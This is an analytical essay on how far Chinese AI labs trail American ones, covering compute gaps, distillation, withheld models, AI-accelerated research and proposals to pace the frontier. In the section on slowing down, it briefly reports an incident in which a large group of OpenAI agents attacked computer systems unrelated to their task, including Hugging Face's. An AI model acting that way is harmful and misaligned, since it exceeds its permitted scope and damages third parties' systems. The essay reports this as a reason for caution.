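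Epoch AI argues that the richest labs also have the best chance of finding new ideas. It points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data, and reasoning models. These companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. But three inventions are a small sample. If Chinese labs had a 20% chance of making each one, they would still miss all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most of today's Chinese labs also did not exist when the earlier inventions appeared.

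Success also brings compute, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. OpenAI had far more money after ChatGPT than before it, so its record partly reflects a good idea making a company rich. On balance, Lin's complaint is better evidence that compute matters for research. He described a lab whose researchers could work on new ideas but whose chips were busy serving customers. The government's AI Plus programme could make this problem worse if it increases demand for Chinese models faster than the supply of chips grows.

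### Can the leader copy back?

Chinese labs publish most of their methods, so American labs can read them. Epoch AI notes that leading labs still follow the academic literature, and that researchers move between richer and poorer labs in both directions. Waves reported in its introduction to the Liang interview that Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, praised DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model and used its training setup for his own models. There is little public evidence of which Chinese methods the leading American labs have adopted.

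American labs could learn from Chinese papers. If this raises the frontier's growth from 0.10 to 0.12 per period, the equation implies that the follower settles at 0.3 / 0.37, or 81% of the frontier, instead of 86%. But Chinese labs also learn from one another's papers. If this raises η from 0.30 to 0.32, the follower is back at about 86%.

Publication probably saves Chinese labs scarce compute, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu readily adopt one another's methods and would otherwise each have to discover them separately. Liang told Waves that a company loses nothing by publishing, because its real advantage is a team that learns to innovate, and that recognition attracts good researchers. His argument is stronger for a company that wants to be part of a wider research community than for one that wants to overtake OpenAI, which can use a published idea with far more chips.

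### Can efficiency make up for ten times less compute?

Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A lab short of compute can invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods could let it overtake them. In each case, the gain narrows the gap only if it helps that lab much more than its rivals.

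Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer labs to invent faster than richer ones. It accepts that scarce resources encourage poorer labs to try risky ideas, and that a company with a far more expensive training run has more to lose from a failed gamble, but it gives more weight to the richer labs' experiments and talent. It thinks copying and distillation help poorer labs more than invention does, with distillation the most promising of the three, but not by a factor of ten. Epoch AI presents these as weak guesses from limited evidence and asks readers for data that would contradict them.

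The best reply starts from what it means to keep up. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute need not fall further and further behind, because it can do later what the leader does now. Li Guangmi told the AGI-Next panel that leading companies' compute grows about tenfold a year. If so, and if the follower's compute grows at the same pace, a tenfold gap amounts to 12 months. If copying and distillation together make the follower's compute go three times as far, the remaining gap is 3.3 to one, which is worth

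12 × log₁₀(3.3) ≈ 6 months

That is close to the lag of recent Chinese models, although the match depends on rough numbers. If compute grew only fourfold a year, the same compute gap would mean a lag of about ten months. The calculation assumes that compute drives all progress, and it doesn't predict which lab will have the next idea. But it shows that a follower could always have less compute and still stay a fixed number of months behind.

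Epoch AI largely accepts this. It suspects the lag has been fairly stable because the overall compute gap has been too, and it expects the lag to grow if that gap does. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a Chinese lab could take the lead.

Optimists also point out that the tenfold figure comes from comparing Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have much more to spend. They add that gains from different methods can multiply. If distillation tripled a lab's effective compute, and better use of data and chips gave it another threefold advantage over its rivals, the combined gain would be ninefold. The second assumption is weaker, because American labs are also improving their data and software. Kimi K3 shows that a company with limited compute can come close to the frontier by taking a risk on a new architecture at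 full scale, but the model was still about five months behind.

A big breakthrough is the most serious possibility, and Epoch AI says it can't rule one out. If a new method got much more ability from each unit of compute, the first lab to use it could overtake rivals with several times as many chips. The other labs would then follow within months, as they did after o1, and the richer ones could apply the method on a larger scale. A Chinese lab could therefore take the lead with one good idea, but would probably need more ideas or many more chips to keep it.

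### What would count as a new approach?

A claim that a Chinese lab had opened a new approach would be convincing if the lab was the first to show a result publicly and other labs then changed their own work because of it. A good comparison is OpenAI's o1, which most leading developers had followed within a year.

The result would also have to do more than cut costs. A method that halves the price of a known ability is valuable, but it leaves every lab working towards the same goal. The kinds of problem Yao mentioned would be a good test because no lab has an established method for solving them. They include long-term memory and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. If a Chinese lab released a model that steadily improved at a customer's work over months of use, and outside testers confirmed the improvement, the claim would be strong. American labs would then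 be trying to catch up, and measures of the lag would turn negative for that skill.

Outsiders can't be sure who had an idea first, because they can judge only from public evidence. American labs publish less, so one of them might already have had, in private, an idea that a Chinese lab publishes. A Chinese lab could also have an idea before an American company announces it. Being first in public still matters, because it determines which idea other labs follow.

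Among the Chinese work that came to market in 2026, Kimi Delta Attention is the strongest candidate for a new idea. K3 was the first model near the frontier to use it for most of its layers, and other labs have adopted it. But the method extends earlier work, and its main gains are in speed and memory. No leading American lab has publicly changed its approach because of it.

The other new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot make models cheaper to run or improve how information passes between layers, but none has yet led to a new kind of ability the way o1 did. Kimi Delta Attention could still prove more important than it looks if its compact, continually updated memory helps models learn from long experience as well as read long documents more cheaply. Moonshot's results so far do not show whether it does, and a convincing test would have to last weeks or months rather than one conversation.

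## What happens to followers if the leaders withhold models, automate research or slow down?

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier while American labs sold their best models to almost anyone and improved them at a fairly steady pace. Both conditions weakened in 2026. Anthropic kept a strong model from the public, American labs' models began to speed up the labs' own research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down.

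### A model that followers cannot query

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers. The model was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors.

Chinese labs can normally train their models on a new American model's answers, use it to grade their models' work, and write code with it. They also learn that such a model is possible. A restricted release removes almost all of these benefits except that knowledge, which still spread in this case because Anthropic announced the model and the UK AI Security Institute published test results.

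News of a high score helps followers less than news of a method. OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed rivals which kind of training to try. A good result on a cyberattack test shows that the skill is achievable, but not how to train it.

Rivals waited at most a little over three months after the launch of Mythos Preview for a public model that gave answers of similar general quality. By mid-July at the latest, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, whose score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is slightly above the estimate for Mythos Preview. Rivals would have waited longer for examples of cyberattacks, because public models have safeguards against such requests.

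Withholding a model also achieves little if competitors keep selling theirs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and American agencies accuse Zhipu of collecting its output.

Blocking customers by nationality has worked badly so far. In Senate testimony on Anthropic's policies, Chhabra (2025) described a September 2025 rule that bars companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Anthropic nonetheless dates the largest campaign it has reported to April–June 2026, and attributes it to operators linked to Alibaba. The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. A short customer list is harder to get around than a ban, because customers have to identify themselves before they get access, whereas a ban relies on Anthropic detecting who is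 behind an account.

If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is right, stopping distillation altogether would deprive followers of a cheap starting point more than a source of new ability.

Amodei seems to have expected withholding models to delay followers for only a limited time. In May 2026 he predicted that China would replicate Mythos's capabilities within 12 months, according to the news site gentic.news. The Chinese trend line gives a similar forecast of March 2027.

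Some Chinese observers think the American measures are already working. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the entrepreneur 祁 (2026) argues that American companies are limiting the spread of their abilities and forcing followers to rely on their own models, data and compute. He cites the latest Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth.

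This is weak evidence about withholding, since customers can buy the models at the top of that list. Artificial Analysis also changed the index in late October, adding scientific research, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer and show a gap that the old ones missed. He gives more weight to another cause, AI systems helping to build their successors.

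### Are models speeding up research?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says models now write most of the code at major AI companies. That alone does not show that research is faster, because researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for the results.

Experiments use most of a lab's compute, so choosing better ones would save a lot of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's best model can match the best human expert's results with half the compute, and that its efficiency doubles every three months.

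If a follower's models were six months behind in this skill, they would be half as efficient as the expert. The follower would do better to let its best people choose, so the leader's advantage would be two to one. If efficiency kept doubling at the same rate for another six months, the leader's model would be eight times as efficient as the expert and the follower's model two times, so the advantage would be four to one.

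The most direct evidence of an actual speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

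METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but says other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

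Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it has begun to withhold its research methods as well as some of its models. The figures also cover well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to other work.

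Doubling a lab's overall progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the old rate and compute keeps growing as before. If *x* is the speed-up in methods, doubling the total requires

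0.5 + 0.5*x* = 2, so *x* = 3

Finding better methods takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of each, so tripling progress on the same chips takes nine times the research labour. After allowing for a range of assumptions, and for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra estimates a speed-up for researchers of very roughly ten times. She calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends on a deliberately simple model. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

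### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag is measured in months, but users care about how much better one model is than another. Suppose a follower is six months behind while the frontier rises by 14 points a year on the Epoch index, so the gap is 7 points. The leader then doubles its pace. The table compares a follower that never speeds up with one whose own models give it the same speedup six months later.

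| Time since the leader sped up | Follower never speeds up | Follower speeds up after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 points, 6 months behind | 7 points, 6 months behind |
| 6 months | 14 points, 6 months behind | 14 points, 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 21 points, 9 months behind | 14 points, 6 months behind |
| 18 months | 28 points, 12 months behind | 14 points, 6 months behind |

In both cases the lag stays at six months for the first half-year, because the follower is still repeating the progress the leader made before it sped up. A stable lag is therefore poor evidence that a follower is keeping up with a leader that has just accelerated.

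Even a follower that gets the same help ends up twice as many points behind. With the slope of 0.2 used earlier for the index, a model 7 points behind would score about 20% on a benchmark where the leader scores 50%, and a model 14 points behind would score about 6%. If the leader's research then hit a bottleneck and slowed down, the gap would shrink again, because the follower would still have six months of fast progress left.

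The assumption that followers get the same help has become more realistic because open-weight models are now much more useful for this kind of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Chinese labs also don't need American permission to use these models in their own research.

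Automated AI researchers need chips, so a lab that wants to run a thousand of them at once has to take computing power from its experiments or its customers. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the benefit from AI assistance as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It warned, however, that AI assistance could widen the gap in ability between leading labs and followers even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because leading labs can run more copies of better models. METR's later estimate suggests that the change has come sooner than Epoch AI expected.

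Followers get the same kind of AI help a few months later, but probably less of it. At best, this help keeps the lag constant. It could narrow the gap only if it helped a poorer lab more than a richer one, for example by replacing expert staff that the richer lab already has.

### The case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

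Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

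According to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had made a similar appeal in July. They asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

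Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, feared that the plan would help China win the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the AI industry should not regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was currently winning. A rule that slows every company keeps the followers behind the leaders.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing it. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a better model would matter more than factories, energy and alliances. These questions weaken the claim that any Chinese lead would be disastrous. They matter less if AI research is accelerating, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

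### A six-month American pause

Whether China would overtake the United States depends on where its progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for a slowdown is how the gap would change if American labs slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models.

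Nobody has measured the two shares, but an illustrative calculation shows why they matter. Suppose that every American lab stops improving its models for six months, and that the follower starts 7 points behind and is gaining 14 points a year. In the mostly homegrown case, its own work supplies 80% of the gain, or 11.2 points a year. In the mostly derived case, it supplies 20%, or 2.8 points. The rest comes from American sources and shrinks as the gap does, because there is less left to learn:

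yearly gain = homegrown gain + *k* × gap

Setting *k* to 0.4 in the homegrown case and 1.6 in the derived case makes both followers start at 14 points a year. The table also shows what happens if the United States cuts off the derived part on the first day. The last column assumes that the pause lasts as long as necessary.

| Follower's progress | American sources | Gap after six months | Time to draw level |
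|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly homegrown | Stay open | 0.7 points | 7 months |
| Mostly homegrown | Cut off | 1.4 points | 7.5 months |
| Mostly derived | Stay open | 2.2 points | 12 months |
| Mostly derived | Cut off | 5.6 points | 30 months |

If American labs paused, a follower that depends on their models would keep advancing, since it would still have six months of American progress to absorb. A pause alone would let both this follower and one that relies on its own research close most of the gap. If American sources were also cut off, it would make little difference to the homegrown follower, but the dependent one would remain almost as far behind as it started.

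If American labs resumed at their old pace after the pause, with their sources still open, the mostly derived follower would be 6 points behind again a year later. The homegrown follower would be less than 3 points behind, so it would have gained a lasting advantage from the pause.

These results support tilmanr and Schaeffer's view that distillation deserves particular attention because it could be important and is relatively easy to fix. But it is only one of their derived sources, and blocking it would not address chip smuggling. The calculation also leaves out American data centres, which companies would presumably keep building during a pause, so their labs could progress faster after the pause than before it. Amodei's plan is milder than the scenario, though American labs would lose the same 7 points in a year at half speed.

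Chinese progress probably falls between the homegrown and derived cases, and the mix differs from company to company. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics and the new architecture of Kimi K3 suggest that a large share is homegrown, but Moonshot's expectation that its releases would slow down without foreign computing power points the other way. The Substack essay *America First* credits Chinese labs with real innovations but argues that K3 owes something to American models, and that slowing American labs would therefore probably slow open models elsewhere too. Given this mixed evidence, an American government planning a pause could not safely assume that Chinese labs would slow down with it.

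### What would Beijing accept?

An agreement that bound both countries would remove much of this problem. China set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, stating that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. The initiative supports an international governance body within the United Nations framework and opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. It does not propose a limit on how capable models may become or how quickly they may improve. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

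This position leaves room for shared safety rules, but it conflicts with Amodei's proposal to combine coordination with export controls, which China regards as that kind of obstruction. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it is also the coercion that China's published position rejects.

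Smaller steps look easier. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not commit either government to slow down.
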